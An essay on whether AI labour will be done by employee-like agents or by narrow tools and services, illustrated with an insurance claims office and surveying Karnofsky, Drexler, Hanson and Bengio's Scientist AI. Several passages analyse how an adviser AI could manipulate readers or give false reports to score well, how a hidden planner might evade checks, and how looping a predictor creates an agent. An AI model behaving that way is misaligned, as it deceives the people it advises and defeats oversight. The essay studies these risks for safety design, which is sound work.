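# Will AI labour be done by person-like agents or by specialised tools?

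## The two pictures of AI labour and the properties that separate them

AI labour is cognitive work that AI systems do and that employers would otherwise pay people to do, such as handling insurance claims, writing software or preparing accounts. People who forecast AI labour have mostly drawn one of two pictures. In one, AI systems resemble employees. Each has a wide range of skills, receives a goal, works on it for days without supervision, remembers earlier jobs and communicates with colleagues in ordinary language. In the other, AI remains a set of tools, made up of narrow programs, services and question-answering systems that a few people direct, much as an accountant uses a spreadsheet.

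Which picture is closer to the truth affects how many people an AI-heavy economy needs and which decisions they still make. But each picture combines several properties that real systems have to very different degrees, and most of the confusion in the debate comes from treating them as a single property.

### One claims office, run two ways

An insurer's claims office might receive 1,000 cases a week. In the first picture, twenty AI "employees" each take fifty of them. On a Monday in November, one of them receives a claim for a storm-damaged roof. It reads the claimant's email and photographs, looks up the policy, writes back to ask for a roofer's quote, and works on other cases while it waits. The quote arrives on Thursday and includes repairs to a garage that the policy excludes. The AI deducts the cost of those repairs, explains why to the claimant, pays the rest and closes the file. When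 the claimant objects in March, the same AI reopens the case with its own notes from November. A human manager sets the rules and payment limits and hears about a case only when something unusual turns up.

In the second version, the same claim passes through four narrow systems. The first reads the documents and extracts the policy number, the date and the type of damage. The second classifies the claim and flags signs of fraud. The third estimates the repair cost from the photographs and a price list, and the fourth drafts a letter. Two people direct the chain, ask for the missing quote, and decide what to pay and what to send. In March, only their memory and the office archive connect the objection to the November roof claim.

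Two people working forty hours a week together have 4,800 minutes for 1,000 cases. That is 4.8 minutes per case if they look at each one once, or 72 seconds per output if they check the result of all four steps. They would be tempted to let a rule approve small, routine claims. The chain would then pay those claims without a human decision on each case, as the first office does, although no part of the chain resembles an employee. Conversely, the first office would have a human decision on every payment if the manager insisted on signing each one.

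### Agents, tools, oracles and services

An agent is a system that takes a goal, chooses its own steps and carries them out without anyone approving each one. A tool AI computes, predicts or advises, while a person decides and acts. An oracle is a tool AI that only answers questions, such as a program that tells the two directors whether a policy covers garages. An AI service delivers a bounded result for a defined task with limited resources and time, such as the cost estimate in the second office.

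The same system can be both a "service" and an "agent", because "service" refers to the limits on the job and "agent" refers to who picks the steps. A service with the task "obtain one roofer's quote within two days" might well choose whom to write to and when to send a reminder. The AI employee of the first office is a person-like agent, meaning an agent that is also broad in ability, continuous over time and human-like in character, so that it can fill a role as an employee would.

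Most current agents have a language model at their centre, which takes text and computes a continuation. The model cannot open a file or send an email by itself, so it is surrounded by software called a scaffold. The scaffold puts the goal into the model's input together with a list of available tools, such as "look up policy" or "send email". The model's output names a tool and fills in the details. The scaffold reads this as a command, runs the tool, adds the result to the input and calls the model again. This loop continues until the output marks the task as finished or the scaffold reaches a limit on steps, time or money. To provide memory, the scaffold saves notes to a file and puts the relevant ones back into the input on a later day. Whether the system is a tool or an agent can depend on a single line in the scaffold, which determines whether a person must confirm before "pay claim"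 runs.

Scaffolds made a large difference from early on. In *Situational Awareness*, a long essay on the near future of AI, former OpenAI employee Aschenbrenner (2024) reported that the language model GPT-4 solved about 2% of the real software engineering problems in the SWE-Bench test on its own, and 14 to 23% inside the scaffold of Devin, an early coding agent. On agent tasks from the evaluation organisation METR, scores from the same underlying model rose from 5% to nearly 40%, though better training after the base stage explains part of this gain.

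### Five scales

Definitions of "agent" vary, and Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, advise against looking for the correct one. They treat agency as a profile of seven capacities, including goal-directedness, planning, learning and autonomy, each of which a system can have to a greater or lesser degree. A robot vacuum cleaner that learns the map of a room and starts itself when dust builds up ranks low on this profile, but they see little reason to deny that it has some claim to being an agent. The same approach suits AI labour, but with a different list of properties, because filling a job also depends on range, memory and manner.

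Breadth is the range of tasks that one system can do. The estimator in the claims office only prices repairs, while the AI employee also interprets policies and corresponds with roofers.

Autonomy is how much a system does between one human decision and the next. The letter drafter completes one letter in that time, while the AI employee completes a whole case or even fifty.

Persistence of goals is how long one objective continues to steer what the system does. The classifier's objective ends with the label, while the objective "settle this claim" has to last through three days of waiting and a quote that changes the plan. A system can be autonomous without having persistent goals. Katja Grace described one in *Superintelligence 15* (2014), part of an online reading group on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Her "autonomous tool" reads scientific papers day after day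 and writes accurate, engaging science books without supervision, but it does not optimise for any particular outcome in the world.

A system has continuity if it keeps memory, learned skills and a stable identity from one job to the next. A system without continuity can still pursue a goal throughout one long case, but it starts the next case blank. An AI employee like this would not learn from the roofs it had already handled.

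Human-like character is the degree to which a system presents a stable persona, with a recognisable tone and apparent preferences, so that people deal with it roughly as they would with a colleague. Writing warm and tactful letters is not enough to give the drafter this character, since people in the office may still not treat it as a colleague.

The table places five familiar kinds of system on these scales. The ratings are rough, and products of the same kind differ.

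| System | Breadth | Autonomy | Persistence of goals | Continuity | Human-like character |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess engine | One game | High in a match, none in analysis | Until the game ends | None | None |
| Chatbot | Very wide | Low: one reply at a time | One conversation | Some, if it stores notes on the user | Strong |
| Coding agent | Wide within software | High: many steps per instruction | Until the task ends | Some, through project notes | Moderate |
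| Self-driving car | Driving | High: a whole trip | Until arrival | Little | None |
| Protein-structure predictor | One kind of prediction | None | None beyond the output | None | None |

The car and the chatbot have almost opposite properties. A driverless taxi would be useless if the passenger had to specify every action, as Chai and Railton point out, and it must avoid accidents in fractions of a second, too quickly to consult anyone. It therefore needs a great deal of autonomy, but only one skill and no personality. The chatbot can discuss nearly anything in a consistent and friendly voice, but after replying it does nothing until the next message. AlphaFold, the best-known protein-structure predictor, has the lowest rating in every column. Its predictions have great scientific value, but people do not usually count it as an agent because it takes no action beyond making them.

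Among these five systems, the broad ones are also the ones with a human-like character, because both properties come from training on enormous amounts of human writing. But a system can have one without the other. A base model, which is a language model before the further training that turns it into an assistant, has most of the breadth but no stable character. A voice assistant with a name and a dozen functions has a character but little breadth. The coding agent comes closest to the employee picture, though its continuity still depends on whatever notes its scaffold keeps.

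### Where the tool picture comes from

The best-known statement of the tool picture is *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute*, a 2012 essay by Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell. He explained why GiveWell would not recommend the institute, a charity that worked on the dangers of advanced AI and later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. One of his complaints was that the institute assumed a very capable AI would be an agent.

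Karnofsky's model of a tool was Google Maps, which considers several routes, scores each by distance and likely traffic, and displays the best one for the user to follow, adjust or ignore. He wrote out the difference between a tool and an agent as two short programs. Both first calculate which action A would maximise some parameter P, given a fixed body of data D. The agent then executes A, while the tool reports A in a form that a person can use, along with the intermediate results A would probably have and other actions that score well on P. If programmers can separate the calculation from what follows it, they can choose either second step, and Karnofsky believed that practically all existing software allowed this. From this he argued that tools should be the default picture of advanced AI, that they would be far safer than agents, and that they could still be extraordinarily useful. He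 was less sure of a further intuition, that intelligence by its nature involves listing and scoring actions before executing any of them.

His examples show that whether a system is a tool or an agent depends largely on how it is used. IBM's Watson acted as an agent when it played the television quiz *Jeopardy!*, but it could also be used as a tool that displays its top candidate answers with a score for each. Similarly, a chess engine is a tool when it suggests moves to an analyst and an agent within its game when it plays the moves itself, which is why the chess row of the table has two entries under autonomy. Karnofsky's listing of the chess engine Rybka among the tools is therefore consistent with Chai and Railton calling AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself, an artificial agent.

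Karnofsky also described a gradual path from tool to agent. A tool that would benefit from more data could propose how to collect it, and people could stop reviewing particular kinds of proposal once those had proved reliable. Something similar happens in the second claims office when the two directors approve small claims without reviewing them.

In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012), Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute granted that such a system, which he called a planning oracle, might turn out to be the best design. But he denied that it was simple, or so obvious that failing to discuss it was negligent.

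In part of his reply, Yudkowsky argued that a planning oracle and an agent both need a model of the world, a way to work out what the user wants, and a method of searching through far more plans than any computer can check one by one. Because the search has to take shortcuts, the resulting plan depends on them as well as on the goal. He expected the two designs to be much more alike inside than outside, and to require nearly the same safety expertise.

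Yudkowsky also thought that Karnofsky had not examined the word "report" closely enough. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, could recommend a pawn move, but the full answer to "why?" was a tree of billions of move sequences. If a system proposed a DNA sequence for a cancer-curing protein, its users could not even check whether the protein would fold as predicted. The natural fix is to require explanations that people can understand, but the program would then choose its words partly by their effect on the reader. If the criterion rewards accurate predictions, a report can score well by causing the outcome it predicts. A false report can score well under a criterion that rewards good outcomes, whenever believing it leads people to the right action. Yudkowsky did not say that any one of these failures was certain, but he argued that "just make suggestions" falls far short of specifying what the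 program should do.

He responded to the point about defaults with counterexamples. Computers reallocate memory, cars adjust their fuel mix and stability control, and factory robots move, all without human approval, while trading programs place orders within microseconds. People overestimate how common advisory software is because it is the software they notice. He argued that in most cases human advice costs too much or adds too little. Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* takes this economic argument much further.

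Karnofsky had guessed that AI experts had good reasons to be unconcerned about the risks, and that the difference between tools and agents was a strong candidate for such a reason. He later wrote for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, that he had changed his view of the experts after getting to know the field better.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) expanded the pair into four types, which it calls castes. An oracle only answers questions, and a pocket calculator is a superhuman oracle in its narrow field. A genie carries out a high-level command and then waits for the next. A sovereign acts on its own in pursuit of objectives that may be long-range. A tool is a system that was not designed to pursue goals. Bostrom's oracle is a broader category than the one defined above, since it can be either a tool without goals or a full agent constrained to only answer questions.

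According to Grace's summary, Bostrom held that the line between genies and sovereigns is fine, and that each type could more or less imitate the others, so they do not differ in what they can ultimately do. They differ in how people might keep control of them, but which type is safest is less clear than it looks, because even an oracle that works exactly as intended can serve a bad owner. Grace added that "sovereign" sounds grander than it is, since an AI that works in an office and has no plans to control the world would qualify. By that standard, the twenty AIs in the first claims office are sovereigns, though they would be genies if each handled one case on command and then stopped.

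In 2012 and 2014 the argument was mainly about a single, extremely capable system, and labour was a side issue. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) brought the tool picture closer to ordinary work by replacing the single system with a large collection of AI services.

### Where the employee picture comes from

The employee picture owes more to economics. *If Uploads Come First* (Hanson, 1994) asked what would happen if engineers learned to copy a human brain into a computer before they learned to write an intelligent program from scratch. The copy, an "upload", would be software that behaves like the original person. It would need no childhood or training and could start work as soon as someone paid for the hardware.

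Hanson, an economist, imagines an uploaded contract lawyer deciding whether to allow a copy of herself. She agrees if the copy could earn enough to find life worth living, even if it must first pay off a loan for its own computer. The copy then faces the same choice, and so does the next one. A handful of uploads who reason this way is enough to push contract lawyers' wages down to near the lowest that any such upload will accept. Many of the previous lawyers lose their jobs even though the total number of lawyers rises, and copies of one woman make up a large share of the profession.

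In *The Age of Em* (2016) Hanson extended this to a whole economy of emulated people, or "ems". An employer trains one em for a job and copies it as often as the work requires. Competition drives almost all wages to within about a factor of four of the cost of renting the hardware an em runs on, and most of the income goes to copies of the thousand most productive people. The scenario assumes that other kinds of AI would be less than halfway to human-level ability when ems arrived. So far, AI built by other means has advanced while nobody has emulated a human brain.

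In Hanson's economy, most of the work is done by "spurs", copies that an em makes at the start of a working day and that end or retire when the day is over. Many of their tasks take about an hour. Using spurs cuts costs by a factor of two or three, but whatever the copy would have learned from the job is lost. On the five scales, a spur has all the breadth and character of a human being, because it is a copy of one, but almost no continuity after the task. So even in the most literal version of the employee picture, the cheapest worker is often one that exists for a single assignment.

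Aschenbrenner applied the employee picture to language models. He forecast that by 2027 AI would look less like a chatbot and more like a "drop-in remote worker", an agent that joins a company as a new hire would, goes through onboarding, messages its colleagues, uses their software, and works independently on a project for the equivalent of weeks. He thought the models of 2024 already had much of the raw ability this required, and that three improvements would make it usable.

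He called the first the onboarding problem. He compared GPT-4 to a clever recruit five minutes after arriving, who has read none of the company's documents and met none of the team. Models that could process very long inputs might absorb all that material at the start.

Aschenbrenner next considered how long a model can usefully work on a problem. Models produce text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and he estimated that GPT-4 could reason coherently for a few hundred of them. If a person thinks at about 100 tokens a minute, that is a few minutes of work, whereas a forty-hour week comes to 240,000 tokens and a project of several months to millions. He thought a modest amount of extra training in planning and catching errors might close the gap.

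The remaining improvement was using a computer as an office worker does, with video calls, email, shared documents and ordinary applications, instead of a few tools that engineers had connected by hand.

On the five scales, onboarding mostly adds continuity, longer reasoning adds autonomy and lets goals persist, and computer use adds breadth. None of the three concerns character, although the forecast uses hiring terms throughout.

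Aschenbrenner also argued that firms might prefer this kind of worker because it is easier to adopt. Weaker systems create value only after a company has changed its procedures and built software to connect them, as someone had to do for the four-step chain in the claims office. A drop-in worker in that office would need only a login and the policy manual. Aschenbrenner thought companies could plausibly still be integrating the weaker systems when the drop-in worker arrived, in which case the economic effect could come as a sudden jump. He considered the forecast very uncertain, and allowed that the improvements might fall short and leave companies with expert chatbots instead of coworkers.

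## How specialised services and oracles would do cognitive work

Drexler started from what AI companies were already selling in the 2010s, such as translation, speech recognition and image recognition. Each of these products takes an input, works on it briefly and returns a result. He asked what would happen if such products kept improving and spread to more tasks, until together they could do whatever a general AI could do. He called that end state Comprehensive AI Services, or CAIS. His account of AI as tools is much more detailed than Karnofsky's, and it includes many agents.

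### A task, a limit and a result

A service in this model starts with a task specification, which describes the input and what counts as a good result. It also starts with limits on computing power, time and the information it may see.

Drexler's favourite example is a translator, which he described in a 2018 talk as a mathematical function that turns one string of characters into another. It translates better if it knows more about history, human motives and, for a chemistry book, chemistry, and it might come to know far more than any person. But it applies this knowledge to the text it is given and then returns an output. A system can therefore know a great deal about the world without autonomy or lasting goals.

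Drexler also argued that strong optimisation keeps such a service focused on its task, although many people expect the opposite. If developers push for quality at low cost, the service uses less and less computing for anything outside its task. Its components, in his words, would have "no spare time to daydream about world domination". The argument only covers tasks that have an end. As a counterexample, Drexler said in the talk that a system that learns to maximise money, with open access to the internet and no checks, could do serious damage.

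New services come from research and development, and this part of the model relies on a distinction between learning and competence. People call a child intelligent for learning quickly and an expert intelligent for solving hard problems. Software developers can separate the two, for example by running a large training process to produce a translator that need not learn anything while it works.

Research and development consists of tasks such as interpreting a request, proposing a design, asking for clarification, building, testing, monitoring the product in use and upgrading it. If AI can eventually automate any human task, it can automate these too, one at a time. AI would then speed up its own development without any single system rewriting itself. Drexler pointed out in 2018 that programs already designed some neural networks better than human engineers.

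### General ability without a general agent

No single service needs every skill. The collection can meet any demand if it can add the skills it lacks, and the development services provide that ability. Drexler described this general ability as belonging to a pool of services and not to any one thing. In the talk, he said that the C in CAIS, for "comprehensive", plays the same role as the G in AGI, or artificial general intelligence.

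Each request has to be sent to a service that can handle it. Drexler suggested doing this by representing tasks and services as points in a high-dimensional space, where similar tasks lie close together. A request goes to a nearby service or, if there is none, to the services that develop new ones.

Drexler used this design to answer two arguments that general agents are unavoidable. One is that an AI which improves itself will almost inevitably become such an agent. But in CAIS the improvement happens in the development process, and the products can stay fixed until the next upgrade. The other is that general agents would be too valuable to leave unbuilt. Drexler replied that customers pay for concrete results, such as a translated book or a designed spacecraft, and that a full range of services would already supply them. By his definition, if an agent offered something beyond CAIS, that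 would only mean the services were not yet comprehensive.

That last step is partly true by definition, and it leaves open which arrangement is cheaper to build and run. Drexler claimed that an economy could have the benefits of general AI without a fully general agent, but he did not predict that agents would be rare. He counted self-driving cars among the many useful services that are agents. He also thought it likely that someone would build a fully general agent unless others actively prevented it, because so many people dream of doing so.

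In Drexler's picture, people keep the large decisions. He granted that competition can push firms and armies to hand over fast, tactical choices to AI, because humans would respond too slowly. Strategic choices have higher stakes and leave more time, so he saw little pressure to give them up. His example was a military commander who asks for several excellent plans, each with a different balance between the effect on the enemy, civilian deaths and international opinion. The system does not predict which balance the commander would prefer.

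### The claims office as a set of services

In a CAIS version of the claims office, the insurer's managers set the goals, such as paying valid claims within ten days, following the policy wording, and referring any payment above $20,000 to a person. When the claim for the storm-damaged roof arrives, a coordinating service selects the other services needed. It sends the photographs and the price list to an estimator, which has one minute of computing time and no way to contact anyone outside. It also uses a quote service, a small agent that must get a roofer's price within two days and then shut down.

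A checking service from another supplier compares the quote with the estimate and flags the excluded garage. One of the two directors then sees a short list of options: pay for the roof alone, pay for the roof and send a surveyor to look at the garage, or ask for a second quote. Each option comes with its cost and the probability of a dispute. The director picks one, and a letter service drafts the reply.

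In spring, claims for broken solar panels begin to arrive, and the office has no service that can price them. A development service asks the directors what they want and whether the policy covers lost electricity. It collects old panel claims from all the insurer's offices, trains a new estimator, and tests it on claims whose final cost is known. Another service tests whether doctored photographs can fool the estimator. The directors approve the release, and a monitoring service compares the estimates with the actual repair bills.

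Drexler emphasised this pooling of experience. If N self-driving cars send what they encounter to one developer, the developer gathers experience N times as fast as it would from one car, and each car bears 1/N of the training cost. Similarly, if the insurer has fifty offices that each handle 1,000 claims a week, and 1% of the claims involve solar panels, the developer sees 500 panel claims a week. An AI employee that handled fifty claims a week and learned only from its own work would see one panel claim every two weeks. AI employees could pool their experience too, but then their skills would come from the developer's next upgrade rather than from their own careers.

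The office as a whole now has breadth and continuity, although no single service has much of either. People make decisions when they write the rules, choose among options in unusual cases, and release a new service. The weak point is the coordinating service, which will do most of what the AI employee did if the directors let it choose the option on small claims, keep cases open for months and write to claimants in a consistent voice. Drexler accepted this. He wrote that a complete set of services would include a seamless interface to all the others, which would behave much as people expect a well-behaved general AI to behave. He also wrote that no bright line separates safe services from unsafe agents. The office would still differ internally from an AI employee, because the insurer could test, replace or switch off the estimator without changing anything else.

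### One trained system or many assembled parts

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who had discussed the model with Drexler, objected in a 2019 commentary that systems trained end to end tend to outperform systems assembled from modules. End-to-end training adjusts everything between the raw input and the final result together, so engineers don't have to decide in advance what each part should pass to the next. In translation, for example, single neural networks had recently replaced older systems with many separately built components.

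In the claims office, a fixed boundary between services can discard information that a later service needs. Suppose the classifier passes on the label "storm damage" but not the fact that moss covers half the roof in the photograph, because its output has no field for moss. The estimator then lacks a fact it needs to judge the roof's age. Training the whole chain on its final decisions would favour keeping whatever information improves them. Mistakes also accumulate along a chain. If each of four services is right 98% of the time and their mistakes are independent, all four are right in 0.98⁴, or about 92%, of cases, which leaves at least one mistake in about 78 of the 1,000 weekly claims.

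The office could avoid losing information by passing on the whole file, but then the services would have more to read. If the file is 20,000 tokens long, the four services together read 80,000 tokens per claim. If only the first service reads the file and the other three get a 500-token summary, the total falls to 21,500, but the summary may leave out the moss. Human organisations have the same problem, which is one reason firms often let one person handle a case from start to finish.

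In 2018 an audience member asked Drexler whether his model was compatible with end-to-end reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding good results. He said yes, and saw it as a way of making services. A developer could train the estimator, or even the whole claims chain, end to end and still give it a bounded task. But Drexler doubted that it made sense to train one system on everything. He asked what single reward would cover organic chemistry, ancient Greek and the movements of a tennis-playing robot, and why anyone would think of these as one task.

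Progress in language models soon resolved part of that question. A model trained on the single objective of predicting the next piece of text can learn both chemistry and Greek, though not how to play tennis. Drexler revisited his account of AI services in 2023 in light of this. He had expected specialised systems to provide specialised services, but one general model could now translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions. He conceded that this significantly, though not decisively, weakened his argument that a single general system would be too complex to build. He also thought that general agents might be easier to achieve than he had supposed, and that someone would probably develop them.

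He kept most of his other claims. Developers still trained models in one place and used them in another, and still adapted general models to particular jobs with further training and instructions. In his restatement, general ability makes specialisation easier, because a model that already understands insurance and roofs and can write a polite letter needs little extra work to become an estimator. He also found base models strange because they had learned to model human thinking without acquiring goals, a theme he returned to in a 2025 essay on AI and wanting. He expected the services that deal directly with people to become functionally equivalent to general agents, with structures that made them easier to monitor and correct. He still knew of no convincing argument that one powerful, unified agent would be worth more than an equally capable organisation of AI systems with separate roles.

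So Ngo was more accurate about how AI would acquire its abilities, while Drexler's model still describes much of how firms use them. But the restatement also makes a service's limits less secure. In the 2019 version, the estimator could not write to a claimant because it had never learned to write. In the 2023 version, the estimator and the letter writer may be the same model with different instructions. Only the scaffold then limits the estimator to estimating, by giving it a short time limit and no email tool, and an insurer can change those settings in an afternoon.

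Hanson, the economist behind the emulation scenario, had long argued that innovation rarely comes in lumps large enough for one project to overtake the rest of the world. In a 2019 blog post, *How Lumpy AI Services?*, he observed that Drexler's case depends on the size of a different lump, the task that a single service performs. Many suppliers can each provide a narrow service if tasks divide into small pieces, but if the natural pieces are large, a few broad systems will do most of the work, and each will look more like an employee or even a whole department.

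Language models suggest that many abilities come together in one very large model, but this does not determine how broad a task each service would handle. That probably depends on how much context the tasks share. When an insurer handles a claim, reading it, pricing the repair and writing the letter all draw on the same file, so splitting these tasks between systems means processing the file several times or losing part of it. Searching for fraud rings draws on thousands of other files and gains little from knowing this claimant's history in detail. The insurer might therefore use one system for the first three tasks and buy the fraud search separately. How general and specialised models compare on the same task is a separate question that only measurements can answer.

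### Networks that nobody designed as a whole

Drexler's services come from developers who know what they are building. In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Nenad Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that general ability might arise in a less orderly way, appearing first in a group of coordinating agents with complementary skills and tools, none of them general. They call this "patchwork AGI" and think safety researchers have neglected it because most expect a single general system.

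The roof claim could become part of such a network. The insurer's quote agent contacts the roofer's scheduling agent, which orders a survey from a drone company's agent and asks a supplier's agent about tiles. Together they can assess, price and arrange a repair that none of them could manage alone, even though no one designed a system to repair roofs. The network is broader in scope than any of its specialised members. It may also be highly autonomous, because the agents could exchange dozens of messages before any person looks at the case.

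Testing each agent separately would not reveal what the group can do. Tomašev and colleagues therefore propose that agents trade inside controlled markets, where operators can audit transactions, track reputations and intervene. These markets would be separated from the outside economy to varying degrees. Drexler warned of a similar danger in 2019, that linked services might together develop agent-like behaviour nobody intended. He recommended studying when this happens, and did not claim that keeping the parts narrow would prevent it.

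The objection about context is stronger against the network idea because firms have reasons to withhold information from one another. The insurer's agent cannot simply hand over the claimant's file. The reply is that markets already coordinate people who know little about each other's business. A roofer, for example, needs the address and the damage report but not the policy. This reply works for jobs with clear instructions and a checkable result, but it is less convincing for work such as negotiating a disputed claim, where the useful details emerge as the work proceeds.

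### Scientist AI, an oracle built to have no goals

Some designers want to avoid agents altogether, at least in a system's most capable component. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio leads the best-developed current attempt. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that explains the world and answers questions about it but does not pursue goals.

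The design has two parts. A world model generates theories, written as statements about causes and effects, that could explain the observations. An inference machine takes a question and a possible answer, and returns the probability that the answer is true. Both follow Bayes' rule, which weights each theory by its prior probability multiplied by how well it predicted the evidence. Simpler theories have higher priors. The prior halves with each extra bit needed to write a theory down, so a theory that is ten bits longer starts out about a thousand times less likely.

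Suppose there are two theories about the damaged roof. The storm tore off sound tiles, with a prior probability of 60%, or the roof was already failing, with a prior probability of 40%. The photographs show clean breaks, which would appear in 80% of cases under the storm theory and 20% under the other. Multiplying gives 0.48 and 0.08, so the probability of the storm theory rises to 0.48/0.56, or about 86%. A director then asks whether the repair will cost more than $5,000, and the chance is 30% if the storm theory is true and 70% if the roof was already failing. The inference machine averages over both theories, weighted by their probabilities, and gives 0.86 × 0.3 + 0.14 × 0.7, or about 36%. A system that used only the more likely theory would give 30%. Real questions involve far too many theories for exact calculation, so a neural network has to approximate the answer.

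Ordinary language models learn by imitating what people write, and people write with goals. Scientist AI would treat a text as evidence that someone made a claim. In the insurance case, the system would observe that the claimant wrote "the storm broke the roof" and estimate the probability that this hypothesis is true. The claimant might have written it because it is true, because they are mistaken, or because they are lying to get a new roof. This lets the system model a dishonest claimant's motives without adopting them.

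Bengio and colleagues describe three pillars of agency: intelligence, affordances (the means to act on the world) and goal-directedness. Scientist AI has intelligence, but its only action is to report a probability, and it has no preference among outcomes. In their example, an image classifier that learns only to fit the data has no preference either, but it would have one if its designers arbitrarily gave one category double weight. Scientist AI's inference machine also keeps no memory between questions, so it has nowhere to store a plan. On the scales used for other AI labour, Scientist AI would rate very high on breadth and very low on everything else.

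Yudkowsky warned in 2012 that an adviser rewarded for accurate predictions can score well by causing the outcome it predicts. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) respond with a training rule they call consequence-invariance. The predictor learns from a fixed set of data, and developers never reward, adjust or select it because of what happened after someone used its answers. It may forecast the effects of its own forecasts, but training does not reward it for steering those effects. Developers can include later events as ordinary observations in the data for a new training run.

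A guardrail outside the predictor decides whether to release answers that might do harm. It queries the predictor for the probability of a specified harm if the answer is released and if it is withheld. It then compares the log-odds of the two probabilities, where the log-odds of p are ln(p/(1 − p)), and withholds the answer if release would raise the log-odds by at least a set threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, an answer that raises the chance of harm from 1% to 3% adds 1.12 and is withheld, while one that raises it from 1% to 1.2% adds 0.18 and is released. But ten answers of the second kind would raise the chance to about 6% if their effects accumulate. The 2026 paper therefore has to assume separately that the whole series of released answers stays safe, and it states that the rule for single answers does not guarantee this.

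The paper also gives an upper limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor, meaning one that adds too much risk even behind the guardrail. The proof sorts predictors into bands with roughly the same training error. Let R be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, and let C be the most that training can multiply that share. At any point in training, the chance of having a dangerous predictor is at most C × R. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the limit would be one in a million.

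These numbers are invented, and the theorem does not supply real ones. The proof takes only a few lines if C is finite, so the conclusion depends mainly on the reasons for thinking that C and R are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because serious harm would require many false reassurances that fit together, which random errors would almost never produce. They argue that C is modest because training gives no signal that points towards harm. The first argument is hard to check for accurate networks, where it matters most, because so few untrained networks are accurate that the dangerous ones among them are difficult to count.

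Another objection is that a planner might still form inside the network and hide behind honest-looking answers. The reply is that such a planner would have to either appear in the explanations, which are readable statements that the predictor itself scores, or sustain a coordinated pattern of errors, which training penalises. The 2026 paper acknowledges that this check might miss beliefs that the network cannot express in words.

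### Scientist AI in 2026 and the problem of the loop

Scientist AI is still mainly a research programme. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check*, an article from November 2026, describes the system as still under construction. It reports that Bengio launched LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropists. LawZero (2026) announced in September that Canada and Germany would provide much more, up to 300 million Canadian dollars.

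In the short route of the 2025 plan, developers fine-tune an existing frontier model to work as a guardrail. In the long route, they train a new system from scratch on the Bayesian objective, so that it doesn't inherit habits from imitation and reward. The 2025 paper acknowledged that researchers had tried the relevant methods only on short theories in particular domains. The 2026 paper specifies what the step that separates claims from facts must achieve, but offers no finished algorithm for it. *AI and World Models* (2026) notes that the 2025 proposal also doesn't define how much the world model should cover. The model may or may not include people's social and mental lives, which most office work depends on.

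Even a finished Scientist AI could become an agent if a program ran it in a loop. The program could ask it what an agent would do next to reach some goal, carry out the answer, feed in the result and ask again. The loop as a whole would pursue the goal, even though each answer would be an honest prediction. Bengio and colleagues raised this problem themselves in 2025 and noted that a user might create such a loop unintentionally. They proposed using another copy of Scientist AI to screen the questions and answers and block those with too high a risk of harm. They added that technical measures would not be enough, and that laws and international agreements would have to restrict misuse.

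The guardrail addresses the objection about danger more directly than the one about agency. A loop that settles insurance claims would normally pass the guardrail because it is not harmful, but it would still be an agent. The 2026 paper acknowledges this. Its guarantees cover hidden goals in the predictor, not the safety of agents that other people build on it. Any agency the system needs should sit in separate code with explicit rules that people can audit. That would be better than a model whose goals are spread invisibly through its network, because an insurer could at least read which goal the loop was pursuing and who had set it.

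Blocking an action can also be the less careful choice. The guardrail in the 2026 paper compares releasing an answer with withholding it, and is designed to treat withholding as the conservative option. In a claims office, a withheld payment can leave a family under a leaking roof. According to the paper, such cases need their own analysis and an agent would need a safe default action, which for the insurer might be to pay for a tarpaulin and call a director.

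LawZero itself is moving in this direction. *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), LawZero's statement accompanying the paper, presents the predictor as a research assistant and as a monitor that blocks harmful actions by other companies' AI systems. It also lists agentic extensions as a current line of research.

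## Why acting systems tend to be worth more than advisers

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer and researcher, expected advisory systems in general to move towards agency, as LawZero's research is now doing. His essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, first published in 2016, makes two claims that do not depend on each other. The first is that a system that acts is worth more economically than one that only advises, because it does not need people to carry out its decisions. The second is that a system that can choose its own data, computations and experiments will become more capable than one that cannot. He concludes that a world of pure advisers would be unstable, since people who let their systems act would outcompete those who did not, for both reasons.

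### The cost of the person in the middle

Gwern argues that a driver wants to be at the destination, and that good directions are only a substitute. Someone still has to follow the directions, which takes time and adds mistakes, and this matters more as the rest of the process improves. By Amdahl's law, if one step takes a share f of the total time, speeding up everything else can make the whole process at most 1/f times as fast. Suppose that settling an insurance claim takes 30 minutes, including 3 for a director's approval. Even if better AI cut the other 27 minutes to almost nothing, the process would be at most ten times as fast. In Gwern's example of automated share trading, if a human supervisor accounted for half the delay in each decision, the firm could at most double its speed by improving everything else, which would be a crippling disadvantage against rivals without a supervisor.

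His other main example is "advanced chess", in which people compete with the help of chess programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, the program proposed moves and the human picked among them, and the human's choices still added a good deal of strength. From around 2007, by Gwern's account, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking the wrong square. The human contribution shrank to preparing openings.

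These examples suit the argument unusually well, because high-frequency trading depends mostly on speed and a chess game has a clear result within hours. An insurer, by contrast, loses little if a payment waits three minutes, and may not discover a bad payment for months. Gwern expects law, unusual situations and the fear of rare disasters to slow the adoption of agents. He predicts that buyers will prefer agents unless they are considerably worse than tools, so adoption depends heavily on how much worse they are and on what human attention costs.

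The long history of passive software is weak evidence about whether users will choose agents now, because until recently they did not have the option. Spreadsheets and word processors still do nothing until someone opens them, and no self-directed program has replaced them. But until recently no program could read a spreadsheet's totals, notice that a supplier had overcharged and write to complain. Spreadsheets also do act without approval within their narrow domain, recalculating thousands of cells whenever one number changes, which clerks once did by hand.

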